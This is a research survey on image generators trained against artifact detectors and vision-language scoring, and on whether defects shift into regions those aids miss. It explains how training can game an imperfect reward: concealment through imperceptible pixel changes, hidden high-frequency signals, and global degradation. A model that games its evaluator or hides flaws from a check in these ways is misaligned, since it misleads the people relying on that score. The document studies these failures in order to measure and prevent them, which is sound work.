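# Image generators trained on artifact heatmaps, vision-language checks and aided ratings: do artifacts move to unflagged regions?

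## The aids, the training loop and the possible outcomes

Text-to-image generators are machine-learning models that produce a picture from a written description called a prompt. Their pictures often contain artifacts, unintended visual defects such as a hand with six fingers or a chair leg that merges into the floor. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had people inspect 30,096 images from four recent generators, and about 59 percent contained at least one artifact.

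To reduce these defects, developers now train image generators to score better with aids, which are models that mark the defective regions of an image or answer questions about it. But every aid misses some defects, and it misses more in some kinds of region than in others. A generator's score can therefore improve because it makes fewer defects, because its defects no longer trigger the aid, or because a larger share of its defects falls in regions where the aid detects them poorly. This report calls the third outcome migration. Few experiments have measured migration directly, so whether it happens is an open question.

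### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, which start from random noise and clean it up in steps. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes how a diffusion model does this. A neural network takes the noisy picture and the prompt, estimates the noise, and removes a little of it. This repeats many times (50 in the paper's experiments). The older Stable Diffusion model used in the paper works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

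A flow-matching model gets there by a slightly different route. During its original training, the program takes a real image x₀ and a sample of pure noise x₁ and blends them:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

Here t runs from 0 (clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the blend and has to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts at t = 1 and repeatedly moves a short distance against the predicted direction until it reaches t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained in *Flow-GRPO*, takes 40 such steps by default. The early steps determine the layout of the scene, and the late ones mostly determine local shape and texture.

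The same noise and prompt always produce the same picture, but changing the noise changes the picture, so one sample may have a sound hand and the next a broken one. In *DiffDoctor*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute this unreliability to noisy web images in the training data and the models' limited capacity. On their account, a generator can draw the hand correctly but does not always, so further training might help.

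### Artifacts and prompt mismatches

A generator given the prompt "a violinist in a blue coat beside a wooden chair" might return a violinist in a green coat, with two fingers of the left hand fused and one chair leg bent into the floorboards. The green coat is a mismatch with the prompt, because the coat itself is drawn correctly. The fingers and the chair leg are artifacts regardless of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues similarly classify green eyes as a mismatch if the prompt specified blue ones, and geometrically distorted eyes as an artifact. Deliberate stylization, such as a cubist face, counts as neither.

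The aids differ in what they count as an artifact. The annotation rules in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) include excessive blur and give a floating lamp as an example of an implausible image. The DiffDoctor rules cover distorted shapes, unreasonable content such as extra limbs, and watermarks, but they exclude anything that takes complex reasoning to find, such as floating objects. Because of this exclusion, a generator trained against the DiffDoctor detector would get no deliberate signal about a floating chair even if the detector applied its rules without error.

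### Three kinds of feedback on one image

An artifact heatmap gives every pixel a value for how likely or how severe a defect is there. On the violinist, it might show 0.9 over the fused fingers, 0.2 over the chair leg and almost nothing elsewhere. Heatmap models learn from examples that people supply. Liang and colleagues asked three annotators to mark points on each image, expanded each point into a small disk and averaged the three results, so a spot that only one person marked gets a third of the full value. The DiffDoctor detector gives each pixel a confidence between 0 and 1. Other aids draw boxes. Zhang and colleagues' detector gives each box a defect type, a written reason and an importance from 1 to 100. For the violinist, a box detector might return one box around the hand and nothing for the chair.

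A vision-language check puts a question to a model that reads both images and text. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, built one under the name ArtifactReward. The program shows the model an image, asks whether it contains unrealistic artifacts, and reads off the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no". The score is

p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

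If the violinist image gets 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", the score is 0.25. The score doesn't indicate where the artifacts are. Repairing the hand might raise it a lot and repairing the chair leg hardly at all, depending on how much each affects the model's answer.

In an aided rating, a person judges the image while seeing an aid's output, for example the violinist with a box drawn around the hand. The rater agrees that the hand is bad, gives the picture two points out of five, and may not notice the unmarked chair. Developers can use many such judgements to train a preference reward, a model of human choices that gives a whole image one score. If raters tend to overlook flaws that the aid left unmarked, the preference reward will also tend to miss them.

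Human labels are not always aided in this sense. Zhang and colleagues had their annotators draw every box without seeing machine-made ones. DiffDoctor falls in between, because the detector's confidence values helped pick the images that humans annotated, and the detector labelled the rest.

### Two ways to train on a score

The handbook *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) sorts the training methods by whether they use the gradient of the reward. For each adjustable number in a model, the gradient gives whether a small increase or decrease would raise the reward, and how steeply.

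Direct reward fine-tuning uses the gradient of the reward model's score. The program draws a prompt and some noise, denoises the noise into a finished image, and scores the image with the reward model. It then works backward from the score through the pixels and the denoising steps to the generator's weights, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score. It repeats this over many prompts. The backward pass through every step takes a lot of computation, so most implementations run it through only the last few, as *ImageReFL* (2025) explains.

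DiffDoctor trains the generator to lower the average artifact confidence over the heatmap pixels that a threshold selects. For the violinist, the gradient indicates how the pixels around the fingers would have to change for the detector's confidence to drop. Properly separating the fingers would lower it, but so might a faint change of texture that leaves them fused, and the gradient doesn't distinguish between the two.

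GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, needs only the scores. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the loop that its variants share:

1. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt from different noise, say four violinists.
2. The aid scores them, say 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean (0.6) from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation (about 0.22). The results, called advantages, are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.
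4. The program changes the weights so that the denoising steps behind the above-average images become more likely and the steps behind the others less likely, with a limit on the size of each update.

The last step requires a probability for each denoising step, but a flow-matching model's path has no randomness after the starting noise. Liu and colleagues addressed this by adding fresh noise at each step, in a way that in theory leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. Their method prompted a lot of further work. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025.

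Plain GRPO applies one score to the whole image. If the violinist image with the best hand also has the worst chair leg, the update favours both. Over many groups such coincidences should cancel out, unless good hands and bad chairs tend to occur together. Newer versions make the reward local. Zhang and colleagues and *Diagnose-to-Generate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) both turn the aid's boxes into penalties at the matching locations in the latent, then compare each location across the images in the group.

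The two methods differ in how the generator can come to exploit the aid's weaknesses. A gradient can push the generator toward a change that has not yet appeared in any image. GRPO can only reinforce variation that the generator already produces, although small steps add up over a long run. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that this difference makes gradient methods more prone to exploiting the reward.

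### The KL penalty and reward hacking

Either method can carry a generator far from its base model, meaning the generator as it was before this training. Developers often add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The training then maximizes

reward − β × (divergence from the base model)

where β sets the price of drifting. For a flow-matching model, the divergence at each step comes down to the squared difference between the directions that the trained model and the base model predict, times a known factor. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes the penalty as an anchor that preserves the model's general capabilities. It can matter a good deal: Liu and colleagues reached the same score on their training task with and without it, but a separate measure of image quality came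 out at 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without.

However, the penalty contains no information about defects. Redrawing a hand may well increase divergence more than changing its texture slightly, so the penalty probably limits large, visible damage better than it limits small changes that happen to stop a detector from flagging a defect.

Training on an imperfect score can lead to reward hacking. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the objective developers care about and r̃ for the proxy they train on, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. They define reward hacking as occurring when training shifts the generator toward outputs that do well on r̃ but worse on r*. Hong and colleagues define it similarly. A looser usage covers any rise in the score without the improvement it was meant to measure. This looser sense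 is more useful for artifacts, because a hand that stays just as malformed but no longer triggers the detector improves the score without making the image worse.

### Five outcomes of training against an aid

Suppose the base model draws the violinist 100 times and produces 60 malformed hands and 40 malformed chairs. The aid detects hand defects well and chair defects poorly. The developer trains the model against the aid, and the score improves. The invented counts below illustrate possible results.

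| Outcome | Malformed hands | Malformed chairs | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 40 | – |
| Real removal | 15 | 10 | The generator makes fewer defects |
| Concealment | 60 | 40 | The hands no longer trigger the aid |
| Migration | 15 | 60 | Chair defects have increased |
| Replacement by a global change | Too blurred to judge | Too blurred to judge | The whole image has lost detail |
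| Unflagged defects stay | 15 | 40 | Only the hands have improved |

A generator could also lower the artifact count by putting the violinist's hands in pockets, but an artifact is only really removed if the hand is still in the picture. Li and colleagues guard against this in their test by using prompts that require the difficult part to stay visible and treating an output that omits or hides it as a failure to follow the prompt. The precaution is sensible because when Clark and colleagues trained a generator to lower an object detector's response to people, its market scenes came out with vegetables and no people.

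In concealment, the defect stays where it was, but training has favoured images to which the aid responds less. The term does not imply that the generator intends to hide anything. Clark and colleagues produced a similar effect with an image classifier. They trained a generator until the classifier labelled its images of bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals took on cat-like textures but mostly kept their shapes.

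Artifacts have migrated only if training against the aid has increased the number of real defects in the kinds of region where the aid detects poorly. Testing this requires at least a comparison with the base model on the same prompts. A second generator, trained in the same way but without the aid's score, would be a better control, because any further training can change how a generator draws chairs.

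A global change replaces local defects with a fault that affects the whole image. The reward-hacking survey lists oversaturated colours, grid patterns, blurry video frames and blank images among the known cases. Blur is a problem here because it can make fused fingers impossible to see. An aid built on the rules of Liang and colleagues should flag the blur itself, but the DiffDoctor definition does not list blur.

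In the bottom row of the table, the hands improved and the chairs did not change, but the chairs' share of defects rose from 40 percent to 73 percent (40 of the remaining 55). Someone who looked only at the trained model's failures could wrongly conclude that the defects had moved to the chairs. A region's growing share is evidence of migration only if the number of defects per image in that region has also grown. Real runs may also mix these outcomes, with some hands repaired and others concealed.

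### Fixing what "unflagged" means

Comparing the number of defects that the aid leaves unflagged before and after training is not a reliable test for migration, because any concealment also raises that number. The detector of Li and colleagues caught 85 percent of the labelled cases of malformed human anatomy but only 55 percent of those of malformed objects. At those rates, the aid would flag 51 of the base model's 60 bad hands and 22 of its 40 bad chairs, and miss 27 defects. Suppose training moves no defects but conceals bad hands until the aid flags only 20 of the 60. The number of unflagged defects would still rise from 27 to 58.

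Researchers would therefore have to sort the regions before training. They would compare the aid's output with human labels on images from the base model, measure how well the aid detects defects in each kind of region, and keep that division fixed. After training, they would count the real defects in each kind with a held-out measure, meaning people or a detector not used in training. The rates from Li and colleagues are only an approximation here, because their image collection came from four generators other than the two they later trained.

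False alarms need the same care. While building DiffDoctor, Wang and colleagues found that detectors trained on earlier collections tended to mark correct hands as defective, because nearly all the hands in those collections were malformed. If such a detector stops flagging a correct hand, the score improves but the number of defects stays the same.

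## Theory: when a partly blind reward would move defects

An aid pushes defects into some kinds of region only if it misses more defects there than elsewhere and repairing one region tends to damage another. A short formula separates these two conditions.

### The expected penalty

Divide an image into kinds of region, such as hands, chairs and background. For each kind i, let p_i be the defect rate (the average number of real defects per image), d_i the probability that the aid flags such a defect, and w_i the weight that the reward gives to a flagged one. Leaving false alarms aside, the expected penalty per image is

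P = Σ p_i · d_i · w_i

The true harm depends on how much each defect matters to a viewer, h_i, whether or not the aid flags it:

H = Σ p_i · h_i

If the aid misses the same share of defects everywhere and the weights match the harm, P is a fixed fraction of H, so any change in the defect rates that lowers one lowers the other. When detection is uneven, a change can lower P without lowering H. In the violinist example, the base model produces 60 malformed hands and 40 malformed chairs in 100 images. With detection rates of 0.85 for hands and 0.55 for chairs, and all weights and harms equal to 1, P is 0.51 + 0.22 = 0.73 and H is 1.00.

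Now suppose the aid detects no chair defects. The chair term is then zero whatever the chair rate is, so neither repairing nor breaking a chair changes the penalty. The hands improve and the chairs stay as they were. This is neglect, not migration, because nothing pushes the chair rate up.

For migration, some change in the generator's weights must remove hand defects and add chair defects together. If it removes a of one and adds b of the other, the penalty falls whenever

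b / a < d_hand / d_chair

With the rates above, the right-hand side is about 1.55. Training would therefore favour a change that repairs 10 hands and breaks 12 chairs, which would lower the penalty from 0.73 to 0.711 but raise the harm from 1.00 to 1.02. If the chair detection rate were zero, training would favour repairing one hand no matter how many chairs that broke. But if no available change that repairs hands also breaks chairs, b is zero and defects don't move to chairs, however low the detection rate is.

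Concealment enters the formula differently, because it changes the detection rate and leaves the defect rate alone. For small changes,

ΔP ≈ Σ w_i · (d_i · Δp_i + p_i · Δd_i)

Here Δp_i covers repair and migration, and Δd_i covers concealment. In the earlier concealment example, the aid flagged 51 of the 60 bad hands at first and only 20 later, which would lower the penalty by 0.31. To lower it as much by repair alone, the generator would have to fix about 36 of the 60 hands.

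### Hackable rewards

Disagreements between P and H are hard to avoid, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed for rewards in general. Their definition compares two rewards over a set of policies. A policy is a rule for producing outputs, which here means a generator with particular weights. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average scores of policy π under the two rewards. The pair of rewards is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

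J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Repairing 10 hands and breaking 12 chairs fits this definition, with −P and −H as the two rewards.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot cleans each room either always or never. A generator produces defects at some rate, though, so the comparison has to allow for probabilities. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, 60 percent of the time, while another cleans the attic and the kitchen, each half the time. The attic-and-bedroom proxy ranks the first robot higher, by 0.6 to 0.5, although it cleans fewer rooms on average (0.6 against 1.0).

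The central theorem generalizes this. If the set of policies includes every small variation around some policy, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof covers finite decision problems, so it does not strictly apply to a generator's continuous denoising steps. The penalty formula still leads to the same conclusion. If training can vary the hand and chair rates independently, even slightly, P and H rank some combinations of the two rates in opposite orders unless d_i · w_i is proportional to h_i.

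The definition of hackability requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which suits a fine-tuned generator better. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. Under this definition, defects can migrate without reward hacking. In the previous section's invented migration case, defects moved but their total fell from 100 to 75, so the generator improved if every defect is equally harmful.

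### Sources of a trade-off

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking, at a cost of C(t₁, t₂), but the tests measure only basic skills.

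What a test-score bonus does to the unmeasured task depends on C₁₂, which measures how more effort on basic skills changes the cost of a little extra effort on thinking skills. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes and the bonus draws effort away from thinking skills. If it is negative, they are complements and the bonus raises both. The best size of the bonus has the numerator

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

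where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of teaching thinking skills steepens. Strong substitution can make the numerator negative even though basic skills are worth teaching.

Much of the paper then assumes an extreme form of substitution, in which the burden on the worker depends only on total attention across tasks. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful and courteous. In the model, any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor put no effort into care and courtesy. If the job is worthless without that effort, the best contract is a fixed wage. This result depends on the contractor doing some careful work without a bonus. Similarly, a generator already draws most chairs properly after its original training, with no reward for chairs.

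*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the multitask model to AI rewards. In its driving example, a designer can easily reward arriving fast without speeding or crashing, but making room for other drivers is harder to reward. The distinction between substitutes and complements carries over well to images, where repairing hands could make chairs worse or better. The fixed stock of attention carries over less well, because a generator runs the same number of denoising steps for every image, and drawing hands does not leave less computation for chairs. The closest counterpart is the limited capacity of the generator's weights, which all regions of the image share.

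*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes the budget an explicit assumption. In its model, an AI system divides a finite total of effort between N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers K of them. A covered dimension has the effective weight λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i, where r_i is its weight in the evaluation, w_i is its true value and λ is how far the evaluation drives behaviour. An uncovered dimension has only the weight (1 − λ)·w_i. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered dimensions get no more effort than under the ideal allocation, and strictly less under further conditions on how effort turns into quality.

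But the theorem compares the trained model with an ideal allocation, not with the base model. The trained model can fall short of the ideal on chairs and still draw them better than it did before training. Wang and Huang also allow uncovered dimensions to "free-ride" on covered ones, as when practice on hands improves feet. Their theorem therefore supports neglect. It would support migration if the base model had already divided its capacity ideally, but nothing in its original training ensures that.

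In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a more precise condition for an actual loss. In their model, people value several attributes, a proxy rewards only some of them, and a constraint limits how high they can all be at once. They prove that if optimization settles at a final state, every unrewarded attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an unrewarded attribute slightly, use the room to raise a rewarded one, and score higher.

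The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes (ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being) whose squares may sum to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and the other two cannot fall below zero, maximizing the proxy sets revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

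The argument applies only once the constraint binds. DiffDoctor's explanation of artifacts is that generators can draw correct hands but do so unreliably, so a base model probably starts with some slack. Early training could then repair hands without making chairs worse, and a trade-off would appear only when further repair required capacity used for drawing chairs. The paper that makes this argument also shows that true utility can fall without limit, but this result requires attributes whose values can fall very low. An image with one chair can have at most one broken chair, so the loss there is limited.

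### Selecting for clean hands

Even without a limit on capacity, hand and background defects can be statistically linked, because each image comes out well or badly as a whole. Suppose hands are defective in 50 percent of a base model's images and backgrounds in 30 percent. The aid detects every hand defect and no background defects, and the developer keeps only the images with clean hands. The share of kept images with defective backgrounds then depends on how often the two defects occur together.

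| Both defective, per 100 images | Clean hands but bad background | Background defect rate among the 50 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (independent) | 15 | 30% |
| 10 (negative correlation) | 20 | 40% |
| 25 (positive correlation) | 5 | 10% |

In general, if p_H and p_B are the two defect rates and p_HB is the share of images with both defects, selection changes the background rate by

(p_H · p_B − p_HB) / (1 − p_H)

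So the same blind aid can raise the background rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The developer could find out which to expect before training by having people label both regions in a sample of base-model images.

Selection also cannot raise the average number of defects per image in this example, because every discarded image has a hand defect and every kept image has at most one defect, in the background. Even in the 40 percent case, the average falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Harm can rise only if a background defect matters more than a hand defect, or if the image contains several unseen regions that get worse together.

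A negative correlation could come from limited capacity, if samples with finely drawn fingers tend to have muddled scenery. It could also come from composition. An image with the violinist's hands hidden behind a chair has no visible hand defects, but the chair is more complicated to draw. A positive correlation could come from generally bad samples, since an unlucky starting noise or an awkward pose may spoil the whole image.

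GRPO compares images only within one prompt's group, so the relevant correlation is the one across images made for the same prompt. That correlation could be negative even where the correlation across all prompts is positive, because crowded scenes probably produce both bad hands and bad backgrounds.

The correlation should also be measured in the base model's images, because filtering can create one. Suppose hand and background defects are independent, and an aid that detects both discards only the images with two defects. Both defect rates fall, hands from 50 to 41 percent and backgrounds from 30 to 18 percent. But among the 85 images left out of 100, backgrounds are bad in 30 percent of those with clean hands and in none of those with bad hands. An analyst who saw only these images might infer that fixing hands makes backgrounds worse.

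### Going beyond selection

Training with a KL penalty is a softer form of selection, at least in its ideal solution. That solution multiplies each image's probability under the base model by exp(reward / β) and rescales the total to 1. In the negative-correlation case, with a reward of −1 for a bad hand and β = 1, images with bad hands become about 0.37 times as likely, relative to the others, as they were under the base model. The hand defect rate falls from 50 to 27 percent, and the background defect rate rises from 30 to about 35 percent. As β shrinks, the background rate approaches the 40 percent of strict selection.

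*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared selection and training directly. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the trained model was its public Flow-GRPO version, whose reward used an object detector to check that the right objects appeared in the right number, colours and positions. On 398 new prompts, a selector that always picked the best image needed about 8 images from the base model to match one from the trained model. About 4 were enough for the four fifths of prompts that did not specify a position.

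For prompts such as "one object left of another", a person selecting from 8 base-model images found a correct one for 52 percent of prompts, whereas a single image from the trained model was correct for 92 percent. Across all prompts, the trained model solved 20 that the base model missed in 128 attempts each. The base model solved half of those with 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning thus mostly made rare successes frequent, but some were so rare that ordinary sampling would hardly ever produce them.

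These tests measured prompt-following rather than artifacts, but they limit what we can predict from the selection example. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows the violinist standing with both hands behind the chair. Such images barely affect the correlation in a sample of 500. If they get the best scores, long training can make them common, and the background rate then depends on how those images look. Training can also combine features that almost never appeared together in the base model's images. A correlation measured before training therefore predicts the results of a short run better than those of a long one.

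The same experiment suggests that detection rates are not constant. Bhatnagar also scored images with a detector of the same general kind as the training reward, and it missed more of the base model's correct images than of the trained model's. In the first human check, the base model's best-of-16 images trailed by 5.5 points when judged by people and by almost twice that when scored by the detector. The trained model's images had apparently become easier for detectors to recognize as correct, apart from any gain in correctness.

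### Over-optimization

How far training moves a model matters because a proxy reward that is accurate near the starting point can be misleading further away. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them, and optimized a language model against each proxy.

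With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d) for picking the best of n outputs

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty's β. The gold reward first rises at a rate that depends on α, then falls because of the β term while the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α / (2β). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward rose for longer before falling. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were close to useless.

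Their explanation of the decline bears directly on blind spots. If a proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high proxy score still raises the gold reward, only by less than the proxy indicates. The fraction that survives is

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

which is never negative. Noise of this kind cannot make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs that drift away from the data on which the proxy was trained, where features that used to indicate quality no longer do. By analogy, a detector that misses defects at random wastes some of the training pressure, while one that systematically misses certain kinds of defect can let the images get worse.

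Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's choices in place of the gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyzes theoretically how the curve and its turning point depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports the same general pattern in flow-matching image generators, with the proxy tracking true quality only briefly. It attributes part of the problem to a bias that lets overconfident updates escape GRPO's limit on update size.

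The role of the KL penalty is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping. At a given distance from the initial model, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. Liu and colleagues got better image quality with the penalty, which is compatible with this finding because they compared generators at roughly the same task score, not at the same distance.

None of these curves shows which part of the image got worse. The gold reward is a single number per output, so it could fall because chairs came out malformed, because every image blurred, or because the proxy had stopped responding to bad hands. Testing whether defects move requires a separate curve for each kind of region.

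### Gradients and concealment

Direct reward fine-tuning uses the detector's gradient, so it is more likely to exploit the aid through concealment than through migration. The gradient is largest at the pixels that most affect the detector's output. If the detector responds to hands but ignores chairs, training pushes the hand's pixels directly toward whatever lowers the score, while the gradient at the chair's pixels is close to zero. The chair can change only as a side effect, when an update that alters the hand changes weights used for both.

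A small change can be enough because an image has so many pixels. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels around a hand has 12,288 colour values. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and the detector's confidence has a gradient of size 0.01 with respect to each. Shifting every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction lowers the confidence would reduce it by about

12,288 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.48

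if the response stayed linear. A viewer would see the same fused fingers. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward hacking under direct reward fine-tuning is an adversarial attack of this sort. They measured how sharply a reward r changes around the generated images x:

S = average of [ r(x) − lowest r(x + ε) for any small pixel change ε ]

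A large sharpness S means that a tiny change can remove much of the reward, so the high score depends on fragile details. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on a preference reward, scores from two other preference models not used in the training fell as S rose, with correlations of −0.802 and −0.669. This fits the adversarial account, but the evidence is indirect because two quantities can move in opposite directions during training without one causing the other, and the scores came from preference models rather than people.

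A generator is also more constrained than an attacker who edits pixels one image at a time. Its weights have to produce a suitable pattern for every new prompt and noise sample, and in many models the decoder restricts which fine patterns can reach the pixels. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu and Zhmoginov, 2017) shows that a network can still learn such a pattern. It studied a pair of networks that turn aerial photographs into maps and back. The training loss required the second network to recover the original photograph from the map, and the first network learned to add a nearly imperceptible high-frequency signal to its maps that carried the missing details. The parallel is incomplete because the two networks trained together and could adapt to each other, while an artifact detector usually stays fixed.

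GRPO can also lead to concealment, but more slowly. If four images of violinists have equally malformed hands and the detector happens to respond less to one of them, the update favours that image. The reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues describes such cases using equivalence classes, which are sets of different outputs that get the same score. A properly repaired hand and a concealed one can belong to the same class, in which case the score doesn't favour the repair. Which one training reaches depends on which appears in the samples and how much the weights must change to produce it. Wang and colleagues expect the exploit to be easier to reach in general. This is uncertain for hands, since the base model already draws many good ones and GRPO can make those more frequent.

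## Tests of how well the aids find artifacts

Researchers have tested several aids on ordinary images before training any generator against those aids. Most tests give one overall score per aid, though some also show which defects the aid misses and how often it flags images without defects.

### Heatmaps from marked points

RichHF-18K, which Liang and colleagues built for their heatmaps, contains about 18,000 images, mostly from versions of Stable Diffusion. A team of 27 trained annotators spent about 3,000 hours marking them. Each mark stands for a disk whose radius is one twentieth of the image's height, whatever the size of the flaw. In a square image, the disk covers about 0.8 percent of the area. One mark might cover the violinist's whole malformed hand and part of the bow, while the bent chair leg would need several. The averaged heatmap therefore shows roughly where people saw flaws,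 but not how far each flaw extends.

Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict these heatmaps and compared its output with the human ones pixel by pixel. On test images with marked artifacts, the correlation was 0.556, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a newer vision-language model that first proposes boxes around suspicious regions, then writes out its reasoning and finally produces a heatmap. Its correlation was 0.571, which means the predicted heatmap accounts for about a third of the variation between pixels (0.571² ≈ 0.33). How much of the rest comes from disagreement among people is unclear, because Liang and colleagues checked whether their annotators agreed on quality scores but not whether they marked the same places.

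Both models were much worse at locating prompt mismatches, with correlations of 0.212 and 0.225, partly because a missing object has no obvious place to mark. Yet ImageDoctor's score for how well the whole image matches its prompt had a correlation of 0.808 with human scores, up from 0.474 for the earlier model. An accurate overall score therefore does not show that the heatmap is accurate.

Zhang and colleagues turned ImageDoctor's artifact heatmaps into a yes-or-no decision for each RichHF-18K test image. The model flagged 94 percent of the images with artifacts at a threshold of 0.10, and 76 percent at a threshold of 0.33. A reward that counts only high heatmap values would therefore ignore defects to which the detector gives low values.

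The usual summary of such decisions is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really have an artifact) with recall (the share of images with artifacts that the aid flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

ImageDoctor's F1 at the lower threshold was 0.952. But 926 of the 995 test images contain an artifact, so flagging every image would give an F1 of about 0.964.

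### Boxes and agreement between people

Most of the images in RichHF-18K also come from old generators, a limitation that Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang and colleagues built SDG-30K with about 7,500 images from each of four recent generators: FLUX.2-dev, Z-Image-Turbo, LongCat-Image and SANA-1.5. A group of 112 annotators spent about 1,085 hours drawing boxes around defects. They checked each image a second time for defects they had missed. Sixteen other people then labelled the 1,151 test images from scratch, which shows how well the two groups agree.

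The researchers compared two sets of boxes by pairing them up and measuring each pair's overlap, which is the area both boxes cover divided by the area at least one covers. With a required overlap of 0.5, two boxes of equal size match only if one is shifted sideways by no more than a third of its width. By this standard, the two groups' artifact boxes agreed with an F1 of only 0.278.

Small differences in where people draw the edges explain only some of this. Lowering the required overlap to 0.1 raised the F1 to 0.462. If both groups drew the same number of boxes, more than half the boxes still had no counterpart. The two groups evidently disagreed about which defects were present.

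Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to two general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and to a smaller model that they trained on SDG-30K. They trained it first on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning.

| Who drew the boxes | F1 at 0.5 overlap | F1 at 0.1 overlap | Artifact-free images left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.035 | 0.237 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.200 | 0.337 | 8% |
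| Trained detector, first stage | 0.255 | 0.402 | 70% |
| Trained detector, second stage | 0.263 | 0.404 | 56% |
| Second group of people | 0.278 | 0.462 | 77% |

GPT-5.4 often put a box near a defect but seldom drew it accurately, as the gap between its two F1 scores shows. The trained detector's scores were close to those of the second group of people. A variant that skipped the written reasoning reached 0.288 at 0.5 overlap, so the human score is not an upper limit. Perhaps the detector learned habits of the original annotators that the second group did not share.

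This disagreement also affects the detection rates in the penalty formula. A detector's "miss" is a defect that one group of people boxed and the detector did not, but another group might not have boxed it either. Some of its "false alarms" may be real defects that the first group overlooked.

### False alarms on clean images

The last column of the table covers images in which the original annotators found no artifact. GPT-5.4 flagged 88 percent of them and Gemini 3 Pro 92 percent. Their F1 scores for deciding whether an image contains any artifact, 0.736 and 0.733, are close to the roughly 0.74 that flagging every image would score, because about 59 percent of the images in SDG-30K have an artifact.

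Reinforcement learning made the trained detector worse on clean images. The share it correctly left unflagged fell from 70 to 56 percent, while its boxes became only slightly more accurate. The detector's reward may be the reason. The location part of the reward gave −0.8 for returning no boxes on a defective image but −0.3 for drawing a box on a clean one, so flagging something was probably the safer choice when the evidence was unclear.

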